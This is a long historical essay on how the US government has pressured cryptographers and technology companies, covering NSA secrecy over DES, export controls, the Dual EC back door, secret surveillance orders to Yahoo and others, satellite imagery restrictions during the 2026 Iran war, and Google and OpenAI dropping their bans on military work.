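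Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by tracking only the differences between two messages as they are encrypted. DES mixes in the key by flipping a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so this step leaves the difference between them unchanged, whatever the key is. The S-boxes do change the difference, but some results are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box share a particular difference. Only eight of the 16 conceivable output differences occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker can therefore predict the most likely difference after each round and chain the predictions together. Most pairs of messages won't match every prediction. But if two encrypted messages have the predicted final difference, they may well have matched the earlier predictions too,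 and the attacker can then work out some of the key.

The IBM team could not make the S-boxes perfectly even, but it could make long chains of correct predictions very unlikely. It chose tables in which no output difference occurs for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each table the difference passes through cuts the attacker's chances by at least three quarters. It also connected each table's output to six tables in the next round, which makes a small difference spread. The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that disturbs three neighboring tables in one round and none in the next. The designers arranged the tables to make this pattern as rare as they could, with a probability of about 1 in 234 for every two rounds. The attack needs the pattern to hold for twelve rounds, or six times in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160 trillion. The Israeli cryptographers Eli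 Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated that they would need about that many messages, and they would have to get the victim's own machine to encrypt them all, which made the attack impractical.

Outsiders found the method gradually. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon published several papers on it.

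The secret had lasted about sixteen years, far longer than the physicists' first pact in 1939. It probably helped that those who knew the secret worked for IBM or the NSA, and that IBM had no commercial reason to publish. IBM also wanted its cipher to become the standard, and the NSA was evaluating it. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Tuchman's later recollection that the NSA asked the team to mark its documents confidential. "They said do it. So I did it," he said. By his account, the team numbered each document and locked it in a safe.

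The government's gain is hard to judge because nobody has published a list of foreign messages that the NSA read with this method. The secrecy left friendly companies exposed, since cipher designers at a firm like NTT could not guard against an attack they had never heard of. It also made people suspicious of DES. At a workshop in September 1977, IBM said that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked it not to discuss this publicly. Many outsiders concluded that DES contained a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read anything encrypted with it. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that IBM had been keeping a strength of DES secret.

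### The 56-bit key

The critics had a stronger case about the length of the key. Anyone can break a cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the work. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who drew on declassified documents for Stanford's alumni magazine, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That made trying every key 256 times easier than with 64 bits.

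Officials were not fully candid about the NSA's role in DES. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a public summary of a classified study, reported that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was enough, but concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design. In a speech the next year, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the charge that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs calls this statement misleading, if not incorrect. Decades later, Inman told him that the aim had been encryption strong enough to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

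In 1976 the standards bureau held a workshop on how hard it would be to search every DES key. Its officials said their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million and search all the keys in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and they were probably right. But standards stay in use for much longer than that. When the NSA proposed a stronger replacement in 1987, the banks asked to keep DES because they had spent so much on it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

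DES was therefore very strong against the secret attack, but it was deliberately given a short key, which made it weaker against the obvious attack of trying every key. Outsiders could see the short key but not the design criteria, so they had no good way to tell whether the NSA had let DES become stronger or had sabotaged it.

### A letter to the engineers

In November 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Soon afterward Ron Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Shamir, then all at MIT, used the idea to build a practical system that became known as RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA regarded the Stanford technique as classified, even though the agency acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had found it without classified material. Unlike Tuchman, they had no clearance and no product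 that needed the agency's approval.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing or presenting work on cryptography without a license might break weapons export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own. The NSA history gives the same account, but adds that he had been pushing the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under consideration.

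Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publishing was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university would defend him and could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also recommended that two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not present their own papers, partly because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students wanted to speak anyway until they talked to their families. At the symposium they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers for them. The government took no action.

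In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) points out that the opinion was internal and bound nobody. The NSA kept telling academics that the rules allowed the government to require this permission.

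The NSA also had some influence over research money, because the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of this work, had agreed to let the agency comment on grant proposals. In 1980 Inman objected to two proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, saying that publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested funding the research itself, but Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The foundation funded both projects, but it required Adleman to report anything that might need classification and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different ones for Rivest.

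### The secrecy orders of 1978

The government had firmer legal authority over inventors who applied for patents. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the patent office sent him a secrecy order, which threatened him with prison and a $10,000 fine. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the office did not say why it had issued the order, how long it would last or whether Davida could appeal.

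Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler that they hoped to sell. The NSA's experts had disagreed about the device, according to a declassified agency article that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. One official argued that the scrambler used well-known techniques and that it was too late to restrict them. The people responsible for eavesdropping thought the device was dangerous. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and asked for the order.

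Both inventors protested, and newspapers took up the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's on 11 October. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA as explaining that the dangers in Nicolai's case were "less severe than originally perceived". The agency's own experts had already said this before the order, so publicity probably influenced the withdrawal more than any new technical finding did. The secrecy law was far stronger than Meyer's reading of the export rules, but officials could not keep either order in force for a year once the inventors had complained in public.

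### Admiral Inman's compromise

Inman became NSA director the same month Meyer sent his letter. He asked a group of senior NSA officials what to do about public cryptography, and they gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or seek voluntary cooperation. The division that favored doing nothing argued that any public debate would alert foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, and lead them to buy better code machines.

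Inman first had his lawyers draft a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years. The bill resembled the Atomic Energy Act and included prison terms for violators. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls on trade, and the NSA history describes the bill as "basically dead on arrival".

Inman made more progress when he visited researchers. At Berkeley he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour, until a vice chancellor asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and say how they would solve the problem. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by a director of the NSA. He said uncontrolled publication of cryptologic information posed serious dangers and asked academics for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities,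 then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial, and Hellman voted in favor. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly request any changes or delays it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result or decline to take part.

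Davida was the only member who voted against. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful for a particular code system. He also feared that officials would cite the group's report to support controls, and that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The system never became compulsory, but his worry was reasonable. Pierce, citing the journalist James Bamford, wrote that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate.

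By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. The NSA history, which covers a longer period, says the agency asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. The agency once helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application. Pierce nevertheless thought the scheme had failed, and quoted Bamford's judgment that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein's figures suggest otherwise for the first years, because the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. MIT was already routinely sending its cryptography papers to the NSA.

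There may have been few changes either because the research was mostly harmless to the NSA or because the agency saw little point in objecting to papers that journal referees were already reading. The NSA disliked simultaneous review for this reason, and worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through.

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the arrangement lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The arrangement had suited a field of a few dozen people, most of whom worked with one another, and a single agency that understood their papers. Companies then hired more and more cryptographers. The export of DES devices was restricted, but by March 1994 a study had counted 1,952 encryption products across thirty-three countries.

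Most of the harm that Inman had feared did not come as soon as he expected. He later said that foreign customers were slow to adopt strong encryption, so the NSA lost less than it had expected. He had also come to worry about the theft of American companies' secrets, and said that today he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. Hellman also had second thoughts, and came to believe that he had listened to his ego during the dispute when he should have tried to work out what was right.

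### The RSA contract

After the Stanford dispute, the NSA relied more on its influence over standards and funding, and it could offer companies money. RSA, the company that grew out of the MIT system, sold BSafe, a toolkit that other firms used to add encryption to their products. RSA had a reputation for standing up to the NSA because in the 1990s it had helped defeat a government plan for a chip that would have made eavesdropping easier.

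Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can reproduce the keys. BSafe's default random number generator was a formula called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that anyone who knew a certain mathematical relation between the formula's two fixed values could predict all its later output from a short sample. In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had put such a back door into the Dual EC standard.

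That December, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. He relied on two people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former employees he interviewed thought the company had made a mistake, but several said officials had misled it by presenting Dual EC as an advance in security.

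Schneier's *NSA Spying* quotes RSA's reply, in which the company "categorically" denied having a secret contract to adopt a random-number generator known to be flawed. RSA said it had chosen the generator, Dual EC, in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in a shared effort to strengthen encryption. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that Art Coviello, the executive chairman, told RSA's own conference in February 2014 that the company's work with the NSA had been public for nearly a decade. Several invited speakers had already withdrawn from the conference in protest.

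The denial and the Reuters report can both be true. RSA denied knowing about the flaw, and Menn's sources did not claim that it knew. RSA did not clearly deny taking $10 million in a deal that made the formula the default. Ignorance is a better defense for 2004 than for the years after 2007, when the Microsoft warning was public. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, noted that RSA kept the default until the government's standards institute advised against the formula in September 2013.

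The reply also shows that the NSA had trust to lose. Coppersmith's paper had given cryptographers a reason to think that unexplained advice from the agency might make a cipher stronger, and RSA now defended itself by saying it had trusted such advice. After 2013 companies had much less reason to do so. Participants in an internet standards body asked the organization to remove an NSA employee who helped lead one of its groups. When Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials about encryption weaknesses in 2026, the public also had this history in mind.

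### Bernstein and the end of the export fight

For much of the 1990s, export rules changed what American companies sold. Browser makers offered 128-bit keys at home and usually 40-bit keys abroad, because they could not easily get a license to export anything stronger. The rules also applied to academic publishing. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining the idea. The State Department told him he needed a license as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's help, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper, but not the program.

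Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. After the government moved licensing of most civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, she ruled against the new rules too. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with her, two to one. The full court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case.

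No higher court settled how far officials may restrict publication, because the government gave way first, as it had in the *Progressive* case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code online without a license if they notified the government, and it made most commercial encryption much easier to export. Bernstein's lawsuit was only one cause. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. A court dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

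In 2015, fifteen years after the US government stopped requiring weak keys in exported software, researchers found that many websites still accepted them and that an attacker could trick up-to-date browsers into using them. This exposed American users along with everyone else.

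## Telephone, internet and satellite companies: secret orders and bought silence

Bernstein, Davida and Nicolai could complain in public, and the publicity helped them. Telephone and internet companies often can't, because the law that lets officials demand customers' messages usually forbids the company to mention the demand. Outsiders have had to wait for a leak, a congressional inquiry or a declassification order to learn of these demands. Satellite companies are freer to talk. Officials have bought their pictures or asked them to hold pictures back, but have never used their formal power to stop the companies from selling them.

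### The telegraph companies, 1945 to 1975

In August 1945, as wartime censorship was ending, Army codebreakers asked ITT, RCA and Western Union to keep giving them copies of international telegrams. The companies' lawyers doubted this was legal. ITT refused at first, then agreed after Western Union did, because it did not want to be the only holdout. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised executives that the Truman administration would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind later administrations. His successor repeated the promise in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked again.

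The NSA took over the arrangement, known as SHAMROCK, and ran it until May 1975. Near the end, its analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month. No court had ordered the arrangement, and the government did not pay for the telegrams. The telegrams still arrived, so the public saw no sign of the program. A Senate committee revealed it in 1975 over the Ford administration's objections.

Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve this kind of spying. After the attacks of September 2001, telephone companies again helped the NSA without court orders, relying on assurances from officials. Their customers sued, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, putting a promise like Forrestal's into law.

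### Yahoo's secret case

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government collect the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Officials sent Yahoo directives under the act soon after it passed. Yahoo refused to comply, and in November 2007 the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo relied mainly on its customers' Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches, according to the intelligence director's office and the Justice Department (*Statement by the ODNI and the U.S. DOJ on the Declassification*, 2014).

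The government replied that Yahoo had no standing to raise its customers' rights. The customers did not know about the directives, so they could hardly have raised those rights themselves. Yahoo won this point in both the surveillance court and the appeals court above it. Yahoo's lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that if the company had lacked standing, nobody could have challenged such an order until prosecutors used the results against a defendant.

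Yahoo lost on everything else. The surveillance court ruled against it on 25 April 2008. Four days later, officials let Yahoo's lawyers read the ruling but not take notes. They provided a copy on 5 May and demanded to know the same day whether Yahoo would comply. When Yahoo appealed and asked for a delay, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. ZwillGen calculated that the fines would exceed $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second. The court refused the delay on 9 May, and Yahoo began to comply while it continued the appeal, which it lost on 22 August. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Timberg (2014), in *U.S. threatened massive fine to force Yahoo to release data*, that courts often order compliance during an appeal. But Yahoo could not tell its users or shareholders why it was complying.

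Yahoo's lawyers also could not see much of the evidence. The government gave the judges a classified appendix, considerably longer than the file both sides shared, which Yahoo's lawyers first saw in August 2014. The appendix included an earlier ruling on the procedures in dispute and a sworn statement by the director of national intelligence that a delay "could cause great harm to the United States". The government also assured the appeals court that it kept no database of information it had incidentally collected from Americans who were not targets, but Yahoo had no way to check this.

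Officials originally told the lawyers to expect to stay silent for 25 years. In January 2009 the appeals court published its opinion without Yahoo's name and with so many redactions that, as Timberg reported, outsiders could not tell what had been at stake. Yahoo could not tell the public that it had fought and lost the case, but according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, officials had the court's permission to show documents from it to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data. Google, Facebook, Apple and AOL eventually complied with similar demands.

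Snowden's leaks ended this secrecy. The *New York Times* named Yahoo in June 2013, and the company asked the surveillance court to publish the records. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the government agreed within weeks to let Yahoo identify itself. About 1,500 pages came out in September 2014, and the lower court's papers followed in May 2016, more than eight years after Yahoo had refused the directives.

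### What the companies said about PRISM

On 6 June 2013 the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian* published leaked NSA slides about a program called PRISM. The slides described collection "directly from the servers" of nine named internet companies. Google's chief executive and its top lawyer responded the next day in *What the ...?* (Page and Drummond, 2013). They wrote that Google had not joined any program that would give the government "direct access to our servers", that there was no back door, and that they had not heard of PRISM until the day before. They also wrote that Google gave user data to governments only in accordance with the law. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also denied having heard of PRISM, according to TechRadar's *Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg speak out on PRISM*.

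These statements were probably accurate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later described how PRISM worked in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). According to a summary on the legal site Just Security, the FBI sent a company "selectors", such as email addresses, on the NSA's behalf, and the company had to hand over the communications sent to or from them. The company's own staff or systems retrieved the data, so the NSA did not have direct access. PRISM was the government's internal name, which a company had no need to know. The handover was lawful because the surveillance court had secretly approved the procedures.

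Google's post did not reveal that the NSA could get a foreigner's email from Google without a warrant for that person. Google could not have disclosed this, because the directives were secret. The companies fairly complained that the slides made it sound as though NSA analysts could browse their servers at will. They could legally correct that exaggeration but not describe the real arrangement, so people who believed the correction may have concluded that little was happening.

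The *New York Times* then reported that several companies had discussed or built something like a secure "drop box" for the data. Drummond responded that the government had no access to Google's servers by that route either, according to The Next Web's *Google fires back against NYT allegations* (2013). A few days later, Google explained that it usually delivered the data by secure file transfer or by hand. Similarly, an AI company could truthfully deny that officials had direct access to an unreleased model if its own staff ran the government's tests and sent over the results.

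The companies' denials also covered only what they knew. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data as it moved between Google's and Yahoo's data centers overseas. Neither company had agreed to this, and Google's lawyer said the company was outraged.

### Counting secret orders in bands

After the PRISM reports, companies asked for permission to publish how many national security demands they received. They hoped the numbers would look small compared with their hundreds of millions of users. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn took the request to the surveillance court, and the Justice Department settled with them in January 2014.

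A company could now report in one of two ways. It could give separate figures for surveillance court orders and for the FBI's national security letters, in bands of 1,000 starting with 0 to 999. Or it could combine all the national security demands it received and report the total in bands of 250, starting with 0 to 249. A company had to wait six months before publishing figures on surveillance court orders, and two years before counting the first order for a new kind of service.

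Yahoo used the wide bands for the first half of 2013, reporting between 0 and 999 orders for the content of communications, affecting between 30,000 and 30,999 accounts. Its users could learn something about the scale of the surveillance from the number of accounts, but much less from the number of orders, because one broad order and several hundred narrow ones would fall in the same band. A company that had received no orders also had to use a band starting at zero. Congress wrote this system into law in 2015 and added narrower bands, the smallest 100 wide, for companies willing to report in less detail.

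Twitter had not joined the settlement. It drafted a report with exact numbers, including statements that it had received no demands of certain kinds, and submitted it to the government in April 2014. Officials refused to let it publish the numbers, and Twitter sued that October. A federal judge ruled for the government in 2020. An appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the restriction limited Twitter's speech because of its content but was narrow enough to be constitutional. The court thought exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching. As in Yahoo's case, the judges relied partly on classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court declined to hear Twitter's appeal in January 2024.

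Some companies tried to signal secret orders by omission. They published a statement that they had received no such order, known as a "warrant canary", which they could drop if one arrived. In November 2013 Apple stated in its first report on government requests that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which officials used to collect records in bulk. Apple left the sentence out of later reports. Readers could suspect that an order had arrived, much as Flerov had drawn conclusions from missing physics papers. But Apple may have been following new reporting rules, which would have made the sentence hard to keep. Readers could not tell which, because a company cannot explain why its warrant canary has disappeared.

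### Resistance after exposure

The companies changed their products faster than they won any right to speak about secret orders. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centers, and Microsoft promised similar measures. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer unlock most of the data on a locked phone. By 2016 WhatsApp had encrypted its users' messages so that the company could not read them. A company with no readable copy of its users' data has much less to hand over under a secret order.

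They also became more willing to fight in public. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead terrorist's iPhone. The order was public, and Apple's chief executive published a letter refusing to comply. The government dropped the demand in March after a third party unlocked the phone. In April 2016 Microsoft sued over thousands of orders, many with no end date, that forbade it to tell customers about searches of their data. It withdrew the suit in 2017, when the Justice Department told prosecutors to request these orders less often and usually for no more than a year.

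Some of this resistance was principled, and Yahoo had resisted when it could expect no publicity, but the companies' commercial interests had also changed. Timberg noted that the accusation of willing cooperation was particularly damaging in lucrative European markets. Resisting the surveillance while it was secret had cost money and won no customers, but after 2013 visible resistance helped a company reassure foreign buyers. Those buyers had similar worries about RSA because of its contract with the NSA. The companies still had to obey the directives, and Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and 2024.

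### Qwest's claim of retaliation

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver. In court papers made public in October 2007, he claimed that the NSA had made a request of Qwest at a meeting in February 2001 and that he had refused because he thought it was illegal. He said the agency then denied Qwest contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If true, this is a rare example of officials punishing a company commercially for refusing a request.

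Nacchio had a strong reason to make the claim. Prosecutors had charged him with selling about $101 million of Qwest stock in early 2001 when he knew the company would miss its targets. He argued that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. In April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 of the 42 counts, which covered about $52 million of the sales. The jury had not heard the evidence about the secret contracts, so the verdict did not test his account. Officials had censored the papers so heavily that outsiders could not tell exactly what the NSA had asked for. Qwest was also in serious financial trouble and later removed about $2.5 billion of previously reported revenue from its accounts, so it could easily have lost contracts for ordinary reasons.

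Qwest's refusal is easier to believe than the alleged retaliation. In May 2006, *USA Today* reported that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records after the September 2001 attacks, and Nacchio's lawyer confirmed it. But that request came after Qwest had lost contracts earlier in 2001, so it does little to explain why Qwest lost them. Other executives may still have taken the story of retaliation as a warning, which would have given officials some leverage even if they had never punished anyone.

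### Satellite pictures

Since 1992 every American company that photographs the Earth from orbit has needed a federal license. The license lets the government order the company to withhold pictures for national security, a power known as "shutter control". According to *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), the government has never formally used it. The magazine considers the power largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because it applies to satellite operators, not news publishers, although no court has had to decide.

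When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country in fine detail. The Pentagon bought all its available time over Afghanistan for about $1.9 million a month. Because this was a purchase, Ikonos's owner was paid, and news organizations that could not get the pictures had no government order to challenge in court. This worked because there was only one seller. By 2020 foreign satellites could take many of the same pictures, and the government revised its rules to say that any restriction should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

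In March 2025, President Trump paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and the US government suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial satellite images that the United States had bought. CJR reports that other governments then became more interested in having their own satellites.

The Iran war brought much wider restrictions. In the days after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, journalists used commercial pictures to show damage to American bases and to establish that an American strike had probably hit an elementary school, killing 175 people. Many of the pictures came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. On 6 March Planet began delaying new pictures of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to fourteen days and added all of Iran. Planet said it made these decisions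 after talking to experts inside and outside the government.

On 4 April Planet emailed customers that it would withhold pictures indefinitely, including those taken since about 9 March. It said the government had asked all satellite companies to do so "voluntarily". Planet would make exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor was already restricting pictures of parts of the region under its own policy, which had allowed limits during conflicts for years.

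Both companies may have been telling the truth, since officials had little need to ask a firm that was already doing what they wanted. Planet was responding to informal pressure by then, while Vantor's conduct looks more like complying before being asked or sharing the government's interest. The government is their largest customer, as the researcher Ollie Ballinger pointed out in a *New York Times* opinion piece summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Both companies' customers lost access to images, but only Planet's customers learned that the government had asked. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, thought the restrictions were "business as usual" except that the public knew about them.

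Officials worried that Iran would use the pictures to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from an American company, and Iran had its own satellite data and reported help from Russia and China. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, accepted the concern but thought a two-week delay would address it. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. The areas covered give his guess some support. The restrictions also applied to Gaza and Lebanon, and Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that they extended to places where American forces were not officially stationed.

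Despite the restrictions, *Washington Post* reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. They checked pictures that Iran had released of its own strikes against older Planet images and free ones from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite program. So the American public learned of the damage largely from Iran's pictures. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the federal Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling pictures of some places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered them.

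The United States then asked its allies for help, and the European Union delayed its own satellite pictures after a diplomatic request, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). All 27 foreign ministers agreed to this on 13 July, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, but the delay was only 24 hours. Planet had begun restoring access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but access was still only partly restored in November. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

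## How Google and OpenAI came to accept military work, 2018 to 2026

Planet and Vantor depended on the US government as their largest customer. Google and OpenAI earned almost all their money elsewhere, and both had publicly ruled out certain kinds of military work. By July 2025 both had dropped those promises and taken Pentagon contracts. There is no public evidence that an official ordered them to do so or threatened them.

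### Project Maven and Google's pledge

In March 2018 reporters revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The software picked out images from thousands of hours of video for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don't want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). Google had won the work the previous September but had not announced it. The *New York Times* later reported that a senior AI scientist at Google had urged colleagues at the time to avoid mentioning AI when describing the contract. She worried about how the press would react, so Google had its own reason to keep quiet.

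Google employees wrote a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers, Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The count later passed 4,000, out of roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company. The employees also anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They replied that this made the work no less risky for Google, and that Google's direct reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

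Some employees resigned. Asaro, an academic who supported the protest, cited a report of more than a dozen, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens. Either number was small for a company of Google's size, but AI engineers were scarce and rivals were eager to hire them. Google soon confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles.

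The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". This was much less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge may not even have ruled out Maven, since software that sorts video for human analysts is arguably not a weapon. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

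Still, the pledge was public and fairly specific, so employees and reporters could compare a new contract with it and ask the company to explain any difference.

### OpenAI removes its ban

OpenAI's ban was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, the company rewrote the whole page and removed the phrase "military and warfare", but kept a ban on using the service to develop weapons or hurt people.

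OpenAI did not announce that it had lifted the military ban. Reporters noticed two days later, and a spokesman told them the company had wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), he added in a second email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new policy would give it "the ability to have these discussions". The public changelog on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision only as making the rules clearer and adding guidance for particular services.

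OpenAI's old ban on military use had been weaker than it looked. Microsoft had a license to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, under its own rules. TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had been using the models this way while the ban was in place. In 2023 OpenAI had also declined to say whether it would enforce the ban.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, pointed out that the narrower wording allowed a company to support the command systems and logistics around a weapon while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. She thought such a claim would be disingenuous. The change also had an obvious commercial motive, since it could open up the lucrative defense market, as Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

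In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA until that February, to its board. The company emphasized his knowledge of cybersecurity, which a lab that fears Chinese hackers has good reason to want. He also knew the people who buy technology for the intelligence agencies. In December OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defending against drones. By June 2025 its head of federal partnerships was Katrina Mulligan, who had worked in defense and intelligence. The Washington Times (2025) reported that she told an audience she was working on four projects, involving the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defense industry, but gave few details.

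### Google deletes its pledge

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. In a Google blog post the same day, *Responsible AI*, executives announced an update to the principles but did not mention that the ban on weapons was gone. When Love, Solon and Alba asked about the missing passage for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025), a spokesperson sent them the post.

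| | Earlier policy | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Google (2018, changed February 2025) | No "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" is to injure people | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
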